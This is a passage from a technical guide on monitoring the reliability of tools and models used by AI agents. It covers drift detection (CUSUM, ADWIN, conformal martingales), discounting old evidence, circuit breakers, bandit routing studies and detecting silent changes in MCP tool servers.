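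Chen, Liu and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by training a group of check models in several rounds. In each round, they find the inputs on which most of the group disagrees with the original model, then train a new group to keep disagreeing there, which helps the new group find further errors. They report the best results to date on 59 tasks. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera images, one version cut the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. Their guarantee requires that, on errors not yet found, the check models are either right or disagree with one another, so it would not apply if they all shared the same misconception.

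A monitor can also raise an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen, without estimating the accuracy itself. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor, D3M. It samples many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and records the largest disagreement between any version and the model's usual answers. It does this repeatedly on familiar data, then raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch exceeds nearly all the recorded values. The researchers compared D3M with other monitors on data where accuracy was known to fall, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the share of shifts that each monitor detected from 10 or 50 unlabelled inputs, on tissue images from different hospitals and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of a standard image test.

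| Monitor | Tissue images, 10 | Tissue images, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M (disagreement) | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| MMD with learned features | 42% | 69% | 24% | 5% |
| Shift in the model's outputs | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the last two monitors did little better than raising alarms at random 10% of the time, while the disagreement methods caught most of the shifts with 50 inputs. The older Detectron did about as well as D3M but needs the original training data and further training while it monitors. D3M was less reliable on a small heart-disease data set. With 50 inputs, it detected 69% of shifts on average and varied widely between runs, while a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected 98%.

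The more realistic test used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to records from each later half-year. Its performance barely declined, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other monitors. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly and all the monitors detected it, so D3M's advantage was in raising fewer alarms when the change was harmless.

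No label-free method can work for every kind of shift. In the refund example, the messages, the tool's answers, its confidence and its disagreements with other models are the same before and after the policy changes. Any estimate calculated from them must therefore stay the same, but the true error rate rises from 6.5% to 10.5%. Each method therefore relies on an assumption. Average confidence assumes that calibration still holds after the shift, disagreement methods assume that the models don't share the new errors, and the label-shift correction assumes constant hit and false-alarm rates. Confirming any of these assumptions on current data requires some labels.

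### Adding up the evidence from checked outputs

An audit sample supplies those labels, and the system can then look for a rise in errors directly. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The system keeps a running score S, which starts at zero. After each checked output it updates the score:

S = max(0, previous S + step).

The step is ln(p₁/p₀) for a wrong output and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct one, where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the higher rate that the system should detect. Each step measures how much more likely the result is under the higher rate than under the normal one. For a rise from 5% to 15%, a wrong output adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the score, and a correct output subtracts 0.111. Because the score can't fall below zero, a year of correct outputs doesn't delay the response to a later decline.

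The system raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. If the error rate is still p₀, the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least eʰ, so a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 checks. Either seven errors in a row or ten errors in 46 checks would reach this threshold.

Once the error rate rises to 15%, the average step is 0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111, or about 0.0703. Reaching the threshold then takes about 6.91/0.0703, or 98, checked outputs. If the system checks one call in twenty, that is about 2,000 calls. The tool gives about 300 wrong answers in that time, 200 more than it would have given at the old rate.

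Raising the threshold by ln 10 makes the guaranteed interval between false alarms ten times as long, but it also adds about 33 checks to the delay. That is a good trade when checks take few resources, but if only one call in twenty is checked, the delay grows by about 650 calls. Checking one call in five would shorten the original delay to about 500 calls. The guarantee is also conservative, since the true average interval between false alarms in this example is tens of thousands of checks. An engineer who simulated the process could lower the threshold to about 3.5, which would halve the delay and keep roughly 1,000 checks between false alarms.

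The same method can work for physical sensors without an audit sample if it uses their squared innovations instead of checked answers. At each step, it must then compare how likely the innovation is under normal noise with how likely it is under increased noise.

### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM needs both error rates in advance. ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one, considers the possible ways to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the older results. One version of the limit is

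√(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2n/δ) and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, σ² is the variance of all the results in the window, and δ bounds the chance of a false cut at each step. The window grows while the source is stable, making the estimate more precise, and shrinks after a change. This flexibility requires more evidence. With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 earlier checks at an error rate of 5%, ADWIN would need about 750 checks at 15% to cut the window, compared with 98 for CUSUM. A system that knows roughly how large a decline would matter should use a test set to detect that decline, such as CUSUM.

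Both methods eventually raise a false alarm if they run for long enough. A conformal test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising one. It gives each checked output a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of a forecast's error. It then calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. A forecast error larger than 95 of the previous 99 has a p-value of 5/100, or 0.05. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

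*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the next step as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. One simple bet multiplies it by 1.5 − p at each step, so a p-value of 0.1 raises it by 40% and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. If nothing has changed, the expected factor is 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches c to at most 1/c. For example, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives a threshold of 100, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. If the source deteriorates and its p-values settle around 0.1, the wealth grows a hundredfold in 14 observations.

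This bet performs badly after a long quiet period. Losses tend to outweigh gains, so after 100 uneventful observations the wealth has typically shrunk to about a hundredth of its starting value. The bettor must recover that loss before an alarm is possible. Practical versions therefore vary their bets, restart them, or combine them with other detectors. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), for example, studies a CUSUM detector that uses conformal p-values. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), three strategies had median delays of 11, 12 and 17 observations, compared with 6 for a strategy given the best bet in advance. This was the easiest case, because the shift was present from the first observation and no wealth had been lost beforehand.

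The guarantee also depends on how the monitor builds its p-values. Leong tested a version that compares every new score with the same 500 reference scores and starts a new bet at each step. The usual proof doesn't apply directly when the reference set is reused, so the evidence on false alarms is only empirical. The false-alarm rate was 0% to 1% across the four classifiers, but this version detected only 57% to 77% of the shifts for the two larger models, compared with all of them for the two smaller ones.

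WATCH uses two martingales to find the cause of an alarm. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the model's errors, which requires knowing the true outcomes. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the first martingale detects the change in patients, and WATCH reweights its old data to match. The second martingale doesn't respond, because young adults are well represented in the training data and easy to predict. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, reweighting can't make up for the missing cases, and both martingales respond. If a new strain is especially severe in children, only the second responds, which points to a concept shift. Prinster and colleagues show all three patterns in simulations. A hospital could see more than one of these changes at once, which would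 make the cause of an alarm harder to identify.

### A realistic test with few labels

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's error rate with prediction-powered inference, combining one verified label with a second model's judgements of 15 unlabelled items at each step. Their monitor raised an alarm when there was strong statistical evidence that the average error rate since the start had exceeded the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

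In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 the researchers added questions too hard for it. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, only about 30 steps earlier than a version that used the verified labels without the 15 extra judgements per step. A better labelling model, GPT-4.1, helped more and brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15% throughout.

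In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only version at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm in the time available. It relies on assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues note are hard to verify.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. If a tool has been right on 95% of 10,000 calls and its error rate then triples to 15%, it takes another 2,500 calls for the overall error rate to rise from 5% to 7%. CUSUM avoids this delay because its score returns to zero while the tool is performing well. A running average is reasonable for limiting total harm over a deployment, but a system should judge a tool's current reliability with a method that gives more weight to recent results.

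### Harmless shifts and slow drift

Monitors that track only inputs or scores can raise many false alarms on ordinary traffic. Leong calibrated a monitor on prompts from one collection, then tested it on a harmless mixture of general questions, computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the threshold on a sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%. An engineer should set alarm thresholds on traffic from the actual deployment, but a holiday season or a new group of users can still bring a mixture that wasn't in the sample.

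Slow drift can go unnoticed if a system compares each month's error rate only with the previous month's. A rise of half a point a month may never stand out, even though it adds six points in a year. A fixed reference reveals the total change, but it also picks up harmless changes in the traffic, and Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments. A system can use a rolling reference for inputs and a fixed one for checked errors, because a rise in errors matters however slowly it happens.

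Small changes take much longer to detect, even with a fixed reference. The CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% could take thousands of checks to raise an alarm after a rise to 7%, because its average step would still be negative. A second CUSUM designed for a rise to 7% would need about 1,800 checks, or about 37,000 calls if the system checks one call in twenty. If two extra errors per hundred calls would do serious harm, the system has to check a larger share of its calls.

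Leong compared how well detectors caught a small, steady change in simulated scores modelled on one classifier. When 4% of the prompts came from a different source, CUSUM detected the change after about 930 prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor became dependable only when that share reached 20%. But CUSUM's behaviour on real mixed traffic is uncertain, since one run produced false alarms on every stream and a repeat produced almost no increase. This problem doesn't extend to a CUSUM that counts verified errors, because the one Leong tested used classifier scores.

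### Monitoring safety and recovering

After an alarm, the system must decide what to do, including how much of its old evidence to keep. A common design is to stop using the affected component. Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that this is often too cautious, because many shifts do no harm and people start to ignore frequent needless alarms, as hospital staff do with medical monitors. Ceasing to use a component can also be dangerous, since a driverless vehicle still has to steer when its camera images look unfamiliar.

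A proposed method monitors safety directly. In one example, it predicts where a simulated vehicle will go and calculates the margin by which the vehicle will satisfy a safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. It puts an uncertainty interval around that margin and raises an alarm if the interval includes a violation. It adjusts the interval as new predictions succeed or fail, so that over the long run the interval contains the true margin close to the target percentage of the time, under any shift in conditions. In the simulations it caught most violations in time, but it needs to run faster before a vehicle could use it.

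Their second example is a program that tries to repair the input by choosing a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, that bring the pictures closer to the training data. It restored part of the accuracy that an image classifier had lost to bad weather and image corruption. For the message-sorting tool, a similar repair would be to translate Spanish messages into English before the tool reads them, with an audit sample to confirm that the error rate falls.

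Monitoring safety is most practical when the system can measure the danger directly, as it can with the distance to an obstacle. It can't directly measure the danger of a plausible wrong answer from a web search, so it still needs checked outputs there. Repairing the inputs can't correct a concept shift either. The refund requests were already clear, and the tool will keep misfiling them until someone gives it the new definition of "urgent". Until then, the system can send refund requests to a person and keep using the tool for other messages.

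## Revising the estimate after drift, failure or repair

A longer record gives a more precise estimate of a source's error rate, but only while the source behaves as it did when the system collected the record. After a change, part of the old record no longer applies. How much of the record the system should keep depends mainly on whether it knows when the change happened.

### Windows and discount factors

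For drift that nobody announces, the simplest method is a sliding window. The system calculates the error rate from the latest n checked outputs and ignores everything older. Discounting fades old evidence gradually instead. The system keeps a tally of errors, E, and a tally of checks, N, and multiplies both by a discount factor γ before adding each new result:

E ← γE + e,  N ← γN + 1,  error rate = E/N,

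where e is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. With γ = 0.95, N levels off at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the record has an effective memory of about 20 outcomes. Each outcome loses half its weight after about 14 more checks. The corridor robot's Kalman filter did something similar. Its gain of 0.5 halved the weight of every earlier reading at each step, which amounts to a memory of two readings.

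An estimate with a short memory adapts quickly but is noisy. If a tool's error rate jumps from 5% to 25%, the estimate with γ = 0.95 averages about 18% after 20 checks and 24% after 60. Before the jump, though, a single error raises the estimate by almost 5 points, and the estimate is typically off by 3.5 points. With γ = 0.99, the estimate is typically off by only 1.5 points before the jump, but 20 checks after it, the estimate averages only about 9%.

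The better factor depends on how fast the source drifts. If the error rate rises by 0.01 points per check, the estimate with γ = 0.99 lags about 1 point behind, and its lower noise makes it the better choice. If the rate rises by 0.1 points per check, the same estimate lags by 10 points, compared with 2 for γ = 0.95.

An estimate from a window of the last 39 outcomes is about as noisy as one made with a discount factor of 0.95. After 39 checks, the window contains none of the old behaviour, while discounting always leaves a trace of it. But the system has to store every outcome in the window, whereas discounting needs only the two tallies. The estimated error rate also falls suddenly whenever an old error drops out of the window, even if nothing about the source has changed.

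A short memory also limits how low an error rate the system can confirm. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 clean checks, so a system with γ = 0.95 can't do it even after years of perfect answers. It would need γ close to 0.997. One compromise is to keep a long memory in normal use and shorten it when a change detector raises an alarm, as ADWIN does automatically.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

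If the system knows that a tool has a new version, it can reduce the weight of the old evidence once, when the version changes. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 calls and the new one has made 5 errors in its first 20. Pooling all the calls gives 25 errors in 1,020, or 2.5%. This is implausible, because a tool with an error rate near 2% would make five or more errors in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20 calls. The new calls alone give 25%, but 20 calls are too few for a reliable estimate. If the system keeps 2% of the old weight, the old record counts as 0.4 errors in 20 calls, and the combined rate is 5.4/40, or 13.5%.

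The 2% figure is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and a bug fix would justify a higher weight than a new underlying model. The system can also use the new results to help choose the weight by comparing two explanations. The first is that the old error rate still applies, and the second is that the new version could have any error rate from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Five errors in 20 calls are about 700 times as likely under the second explanation, so the system should drop the old record. One error in 20 would be about six times as likely under the first, so the system could keep most of it.

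In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) tested how much old evidence helps or harms a program of the same name, which sends each request to one of several language models and learns from the quality of the answers. The program started with a record of three models' earlier performance, which counted as 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. The table gives the median regret, which is the total quality lost over 1,824 requests compared with always picking the best model for each one. Without old evidence, the median regret was 78.2.

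| Old evidence | Counted as 10 | Counted as 100 | Counted as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative of current requests | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Scores of the best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

Old evidence with a small weight reduced regret by 17% when it was sound and did no harm on average when it was badly wrong. With a large weight, the same wrong evidence increased regret by 37%. The amount of old evidence mattered much less than how representative it was, because a random fifth of the earlier prompts worked as well as the full set. The version with no old evidence also explored more, so comparing against it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the old evidence.

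Evidence can also carry over between different tools. *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (Müller, 2025) compared two programs in a small simulation where tools appeared and disappeared over four phases. One program learned about each tool separately and had to start again whenever the number of tools changed. The other learned which kinds of tool description suit which kinds of request, so it could immediately make a reasonable guess about a new tool. Over 10,000 steps, its total regret was roughly 10 to 20, while the first program's exceeded 1,000. The simulation favoured the second program because a tool's success depended on how well its description matched the request. If a vendor released a worse version of a tool under the same description, the program would overestimate the new version's reliability.

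Some parts of a physical instrument's record remain more useful than others after a repair. A thermometer with a new probe needs a new bias correction, but the drift rate of earlier probes of the same type still helps in choosing the first recalibration date. Similarly, a system that moves to a new model from the same vendor might discard the old error rate but keep its record of how often the vendor's models change.

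### Circuit breakers

Gradually revising a tool's error rate is too slow when the tool stops responding. Software engineers often use a circuit breaker, a pattern that Michael Nygard popularized in his 2007 book *Release It!*. Normally the breaker is closed and all calls go through. If failures exceed a limit, such as five in a row, the breaker opens. The program then stops calling the service and immediately uses a fallback or reports an error. After a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, it sends one trial call. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise the program waits again, often for longer. The breaker keeps the program from waiting through repeated timeouts and gives an overloaded service time to recover.

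Gateways that pass agents' calls to outside providers have similar mechanisms. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, describe how the gateways Portkey and LiteLLM combine cooldown periods with priority lists and fallbacks. They point out that such rules take little account of the quality of results. A search provider that promptly returns irrelevant results causes no errors or timeouts, so the breaker stays closed.

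For silent failures, the system has to check the content of the trial answers. One correct answer is weak evidence, because a tool that is still wrong 30% of the time would pass a single trial 70% of the time. It would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Showing that its error rate is below 5% takes about 60 correct answers in a row. The system could restore traffic in stages, checking every answer at first and fewer as correct answers accumulate.

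The system should count timeouts separately from wrong answers. Suppose a tool was wrong on 1% of calls before an outage, and the same version comes back afterwards. The outage should change the system's estimate of how often the tool is unavailable but leave the 1% error rate as it was. If the system counts both together, the tool will look inaccurate long after it has recovered. If the vendor ended the outage by installing a new version, the system should treat the tool's return as a version change.

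After a failed call, an agent may need to switch tools rather than wait. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a test of how agents recover from tool failures, distinguishes cases in which another try can work, cases in which the agent must switch tools, and cases in which no workable path remains. It gives agents a memory that lists alternative tools and how often recovery succeeded, estimated from deliberately injected failures. This memory produced large improvements without further training. A system could use a similar record to set how long a circuit breaker waits, since a tool that usually recovers within seconds doesn't need a ten-minute cooldown.

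### Trying a distrusted source again

A circuit breaker makes trial calls by design, but a system that simply picks the source with the best record doesn't, so it can miss a repair. Occasional calls to the other sources solve this problem and add few errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day to a tool that is right 90% of the time, and an alternative has a record of 60%. Sending 1% of the calls to the alternative causes about 30 extra errors a day. If the vendor then repairs the alternative so that it is right 97% of the time, a day's 100 trial calls make the improvement obvious. Switching to it avoids about 700 errors a day, which is more than three weeks of trials add.

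For a search or a calculation, the system can avoid even those 30 errors by calling both tools and acting only on the trusted one's answer. The system can't do this with a tool that makes payments or sends messages. Samani and Atkeson describe another way to learn about alternatives, which Paudel and colleagues used with a robot that searches for objects. The robot chose among several search strategies and, after each trial, used offline replay to add to its evidence. In simulation, it searched more efficiently this way than with a standard method that also adapts its choices.

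That standard method comes from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. It gives each option a score that includes a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the highest. A simple version is

score = estimated success rate + α/√N,

where N is the discounted number of outcomes and α sets how much to explore. Take α = 0.3, a discount factor of 0.95 and 20 outcomes for each tool. The tool with 90% success scores 0.97 and the one with 60% scores 0.67, so the system uses the first. If each new request discounts the records of both tools, the unused tool's success rate stays at 60%, because its two tallies shrink in proportion. Its N also shrinks, however, so its bonus grows, and after about 66 requests it gets another trial.

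If the system discounts a tool's record only when it calls that tool, the unused tool's score stays at 0.67. The system will call it again only if the first tool gets worse.

### RATED

*RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) uses a discounted bandit to choose from a large catalogue of tools. Its benchmark, EcoAgent, has 5,172 tools from the open-source agent platforms LangChain, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and n8n. More than half of the tools collected had serious flaws, such as broken links or missing authentication. A small language model wrote about 69,500 training requests, which the benchmark combines with the tools to form over 210,000 pairs, some matching and some deliberately mismatched. The main tests use another 6,379 requests from an existing data set.

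For each request, a neural network first turns the text into a list of numbers, x, and selects the ten tools whose descriptions match it best. RATED then reorders these ten using a record of past calls. Each tool has a matrix A and a vector b. After a call, RATED updates them for the tool it chose:

A ← 0.95A + xxᵀ
b ← 0.95b + yx

Here y is 1 if the call succeeded and 0 if it returned an error or timed out. The tool's reliability score for a new request is

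θᵀx + 0.1√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ = A⁻¹b.

The first term is the predicted chance of success and the second is the bonus for uncertainty. If every request had x = 1, A would be the discounted number of calls, b the discounted number of successes, and θ the success rate, as in the simple version. With a longer x, the system can also record that a tool works for some kinds of request and fails for others.

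The final ranking weights the match between request and description at 0.75, the reliability score at 0.15 and a score based on the catalogue entry at 0.10. The catalogue score also supplies the starting estimate for a new tool. It depends on which platform lists the tool, the length of its documentation and whether its name fits its description, so it is at best a rough guess about reliability. With these weights, a bad record can't always push a tool down the list. If a tool's predicted success falls from 1 to 0, it loses 0.15 points, which a lead of 0.2 in the description match offsets.

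To test the system, Chen and Liao simulated an outage that began after 2,000 requests and never ended. They ranked the tools by how often they were the right choice, left the most popular 10% working, and made the next 20% or 30% fail. They then measured the next 3,000 selections. These are the results at the 30% failure rate:

| Method | Selections of failed tools | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM retriever | 86.2% | 10.5% |
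| RATED without feedback | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |
| Blacklist after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| Try up to three tools per request | 19.1% | 82.9% |

Most of the paper's headline fall, from 86.2% to 2.9%, comes from the comparison with ToolLLM's retriever, a different program that matches these tools poorly, rather than from learning about failures. ToolLLM's retriever ranked the right tool first for only 22% of the real requests, compared with 52% for RATED. Feedback alone accounts for the fall from 19.4% to 2.9%, which is still large. Task success rose by only 3.4 points, partly because a selection counted as a success only if it was both the designated tool and available, so a working substitute for a failed tool didn't count.

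Two much simpler methods did about as well as RATED. Blacklisting avoided failed tools slightly more often. Retrying had slightly higher task success, although it kept selecting failed tools because it kept no record between requests. Retrying can take up to three calls per request, while RATED makes one and adds less than 0.2 milliseconds to the selection. A system could try another tool immediately and also record the failure for later requests. Chen and Liao also tested a simpler record that ignores the request's content. It selected failed tools 13.2% of the time, which is surprising because the simulated outages affected every request to a tool equally.

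The permanent outage in the test favoured blacklisting, since a tool that failed once would never work again. In practice, a healthy tool that times out on 1% of calls has only a 37% chance of completing 100 calls without a failure, so a permanent blacklist would eventually exclude most good tools. The test also didn't cover repairs, which RATED could easily miss. Its updates discount only the chosen tool's record, so a rejected tool keeps the same score for the same request even after it is repaired.

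The feedback also captures only failures that produce an error. When a tool returns a wrong answer without an error, y = 1 and the tool's record improves. To make RATED sensitive to accuracy, an engineer would have to set y from checked answers, which are available for only some calls and often arrive late.

### Providers and models whose quality changes

Speed can hide poor quality in a similar way. Chu and colleagues studied how to choose among providers of the same service, such as the search engines Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo. A small language model judged the quality of each answer, and the router kept a sliding window of these judgements for each provider. A common approach adds up points for quality and for speed, so a fast provider can win with bad answers. Chu and colleagues instead divide quality by a measure of time:

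score = quality / (1 + delay/limit).

A provider with quality 0.65 that uses all of a 1.5-second time limit scores 0.325, while an instant provider with quality 0.1 scores 0.1. In a test with three providers whose accuracies were 64%, 52% and 12%, a bandit that added quality and speed points together answered 41% to 46% of questions correctly, because it often chose the fast but poor provider. The new router answered 58% to 63% correctly. Always using the most accurate provider gave 63% to 66%, but 30% of its answers missed the time limit.

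These tests included overloaded providers that later recovered, but only their speed changed, because the quality of their answers came from a fixed table. The router also reduces the uncertainty bonus of any provider it currently rates below the best. This saves calls while the rating is right, but would delay discovering that a poor provider has improved.

ParetoBandit has a better mechanism for noticing a repair. It uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives it a memory of about 333 requests, and counts every request since a model's last update, including those sent to other models. It also increases the uncertainty bonus of unused models, to about 4.5 times as large after 1,000 requests and at most about 14 times. Without that limit, the bonus would eventually force the program to use an expensive model whatever its budget.

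Taberner-Miller tested how requests were divided among three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro, when one of them temporarily got worse. Another language model had scored all their answers in advance. All three models performed normally for the first 608 requests. For the next 608, Mistral's average score fell from about 0.92 to 0.75, while its price and response stayed normal. For the last 608, its quality returned. With a moderate budget, Mistral's share of the requests fell from 71% to 50%, then rose only to 54%. Average quality in the last phase was still 97.5% of its original level, because the other models handled many of the requests well. Someone looking only at quality would therefore think the system had almost fully recovered, although Mistral was getting a quarter fewer requests than before.

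The return is slow because bad results lose half their weight only after about 231 requests, and because the penalty for a model's price can outweigh its uncertainty bonus when the budget is tight. The program regained at least 97% of its original quality for declines of up to about 17% when it had 608 requests after the repair, and for declines of up to about 30% when it had 1,216. For larger declines, Taberner-Miller suggests that operators could demote the model themselves.

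A repaired model could return faster if the system treated it as new. When Taberner-Miller added a fourth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the program had to send it 20 requests before judging it. The model gained a steady share of the traffic within about 142 requests in all 80 runs when it was good and cheap, and the program rejected it every time when the experiment made it bad. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit for a related decision, whether a scientific agent should use a tool it knows or try an unfamiliar one. One of the bandit's four inputs is how often unfamiliar tools have worked before, so a run of failures makes further trials less likely.

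All of ParetoBandit's results come from stored answers, and the program received a quality score for every request. A deployed system might check only one answer in 20. A memory of 333 requests would then contain about 17 checked answers, making the estimate as noisy as one with a discount factor of about 0.94 per check. To keep the evidence of 333 checks, the memory would have to cover about 6,700 requests, and the system would take correspondingly longer to notice a decline or a repair.

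## Detecting that a tool has been changed or replaced

A system can discount a tool's old record when the tool gets a new version, but the vendor may not announce the change, so the system may have to detect it. An audit sample reveals a harmful change only after the tool has given enough wrong answers. Comparing the tool's responses with ones recorded earlier can be faster and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can't show whether the tool has become better or worse.

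### What can change behind a tool's name

Many language-model agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools on separate servers. A server sends the agent a definition of each tool, with its name, description and parameters. The agent calls a tool by sending back its name and arguments. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that this call doesn't identify the code that will handle it.

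Tool definitions change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. They also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

They used these histories to derive eleven kinds of change at three levels. At the tool level, a developer adds, replaces, deletes or integrates tools. At the parameter level, the developer expands, constrains, prunes or restructures the inputs. At the description level, the developer rewrites the text about the tool, its parameters or both. A language model then applied these changes to the code of 123 servers, and 12 models attempted 201 tasks on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Anthropic's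 Claude Sonnet 4.6, with more errors in planning and reasoning. Adding or modifying tools did the most harm, while removing redundant ones had little effect.

The agents in this benchmark could read the new definitions, so the losses measure how badly they adapted to visible changes. Other changes show up little or not at all in a tool's definition. A developer can change what the tool does when the agent omits an argument, rewrite the tool's code, or update the data or model that supplies its answers.

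### The same call with a different effect

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a code repository. When an agent calls it with only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one.

Suppose an agent reads the 1.4 definition and correctly leaves out the privacy setting, because the task requires a private repository and 1.4 creates one by default. While the call waits for a person's approval, an operator rolls the server back to 1.3. The approved call is still valid, but it now creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this reversal with the released versions, recording the requests without creating any repositories. They found a similar reversal in two preview releases of Microsoft's Azure server, where omitting an argument disabled public network access in the newer release but enabled it in the older one.

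This can happen without a rollback. When the researchers ran old and new copies of the GitHub server side by side, every short call that the load balancer sent to an old copy requested a public repository. In another test, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an artificial tool's default changed while calls were waiting for permission. The server announced the update, but the software running the agent kept the existing arguments, and all 12 waiting calls had the new effect.

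The simplest protection is for the agent to specify every argument that matters in its call. A call that explicitly requested a private repository created one under both versions of the tool. This protection works only for settings the agent knows about and can control.

### What version pins and definition hashes miss

A version pin makes the installer use one exact release of a tool. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and practically any edit to the text changes the code. A system can store the hash of each tool definition a person has approved and request new approval when the hash changes. This would catch the GitHub reversal, provided the system checks the hash again just before the call runs.

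A definition hash does not detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. Kim and Kang give two examples. Two releases of a reference server for the version-control program Git have the same relevant definition, but the older one treats an argument as a command option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects the call. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, changed data in its supposedly read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. A pin would have distinguished these releases, but the newer release is safer in both pairs, so a system pinned to the older one would have kept the flaw.

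A package usually depends on other packages, and pinning it doesn't fix their versions unless someone has locked those too. Pinning a local program also doesn't prevent changes to a remote service that it gets its answers from.

| What changes | Example | Definition hash | Version pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A train-ticket search gains a minimum-price option | Detects it | Prevents it |
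| A default stated in the definition | Repository visibility on GitHub | Detects it | Prevents it |
| Implementation | DBHub's read-only mode | Misses it | Prevents it |
| A package that the tool depends on | A new validation library words its errors differently | Misses it | Misses it unless locked |
| Data or a model behind the tool | A documentation service returns other recommendations | Misses it | Misses it |

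Strict pinning also blocks calls that would have been safe. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting while the server's version changed. The new version would have carried out three as intended and made the other three public. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, while approving the new version as a whole let all six through. Their own program analysed the server's source code to predict what each call would do, so it completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. It therefore suits open-source servers whose code somebody has reviewed, but is no use for a closed service.

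### Comparing a tool with its recorded responses

For a closed service, the remaining option is to send it test inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a procedure for MCP tools:

1. While the tool is trusted, the system generates up to 512 probes from its definition, covering boundary values, listed options, and required and optional fields, and stores the responses in a bank.
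2. It strips out fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the remaining fields by name, and rounds decimals.
3. Before a later use, it sends a secret random subset of the probes to every tool that claims to be the trusted one.
4. It scores each new response from 0 (same as the stored one) to 1 (completely different), then averages the scores for each candidate.
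5. It chooses the candidate with the lowest average, but abstains if even that average is too high or if the runner-up is too close.

The subset of probes is secret because an impostor that knew them could pass the check by answering only those correctly. A system that abstains can ask a person or use another tool.

The number of probes depends mainly on the margin γ. This is how much higher the average score of any wrong candidate would be than that of the right tool, if the system could send every possible probe. With c candidates, one of which is the right tool, the lowest average belongs to the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent probes m satisfies

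m > (2/γ²) × ln(2c/δ).

For a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and a 5% error probability, this is 8 × ln 360, or 48 probes. For a margin of 0.1 it is about 1,180. The number of candidates matters far less. With 90 candidates and a margin of 0.5, 66 probes are enough, although the system must send them to all 90. These figures are for a system that always picks the nearest candidate. If it may abstain, guaranteeing a decision takes four times as many probes, or 189 in the first example.

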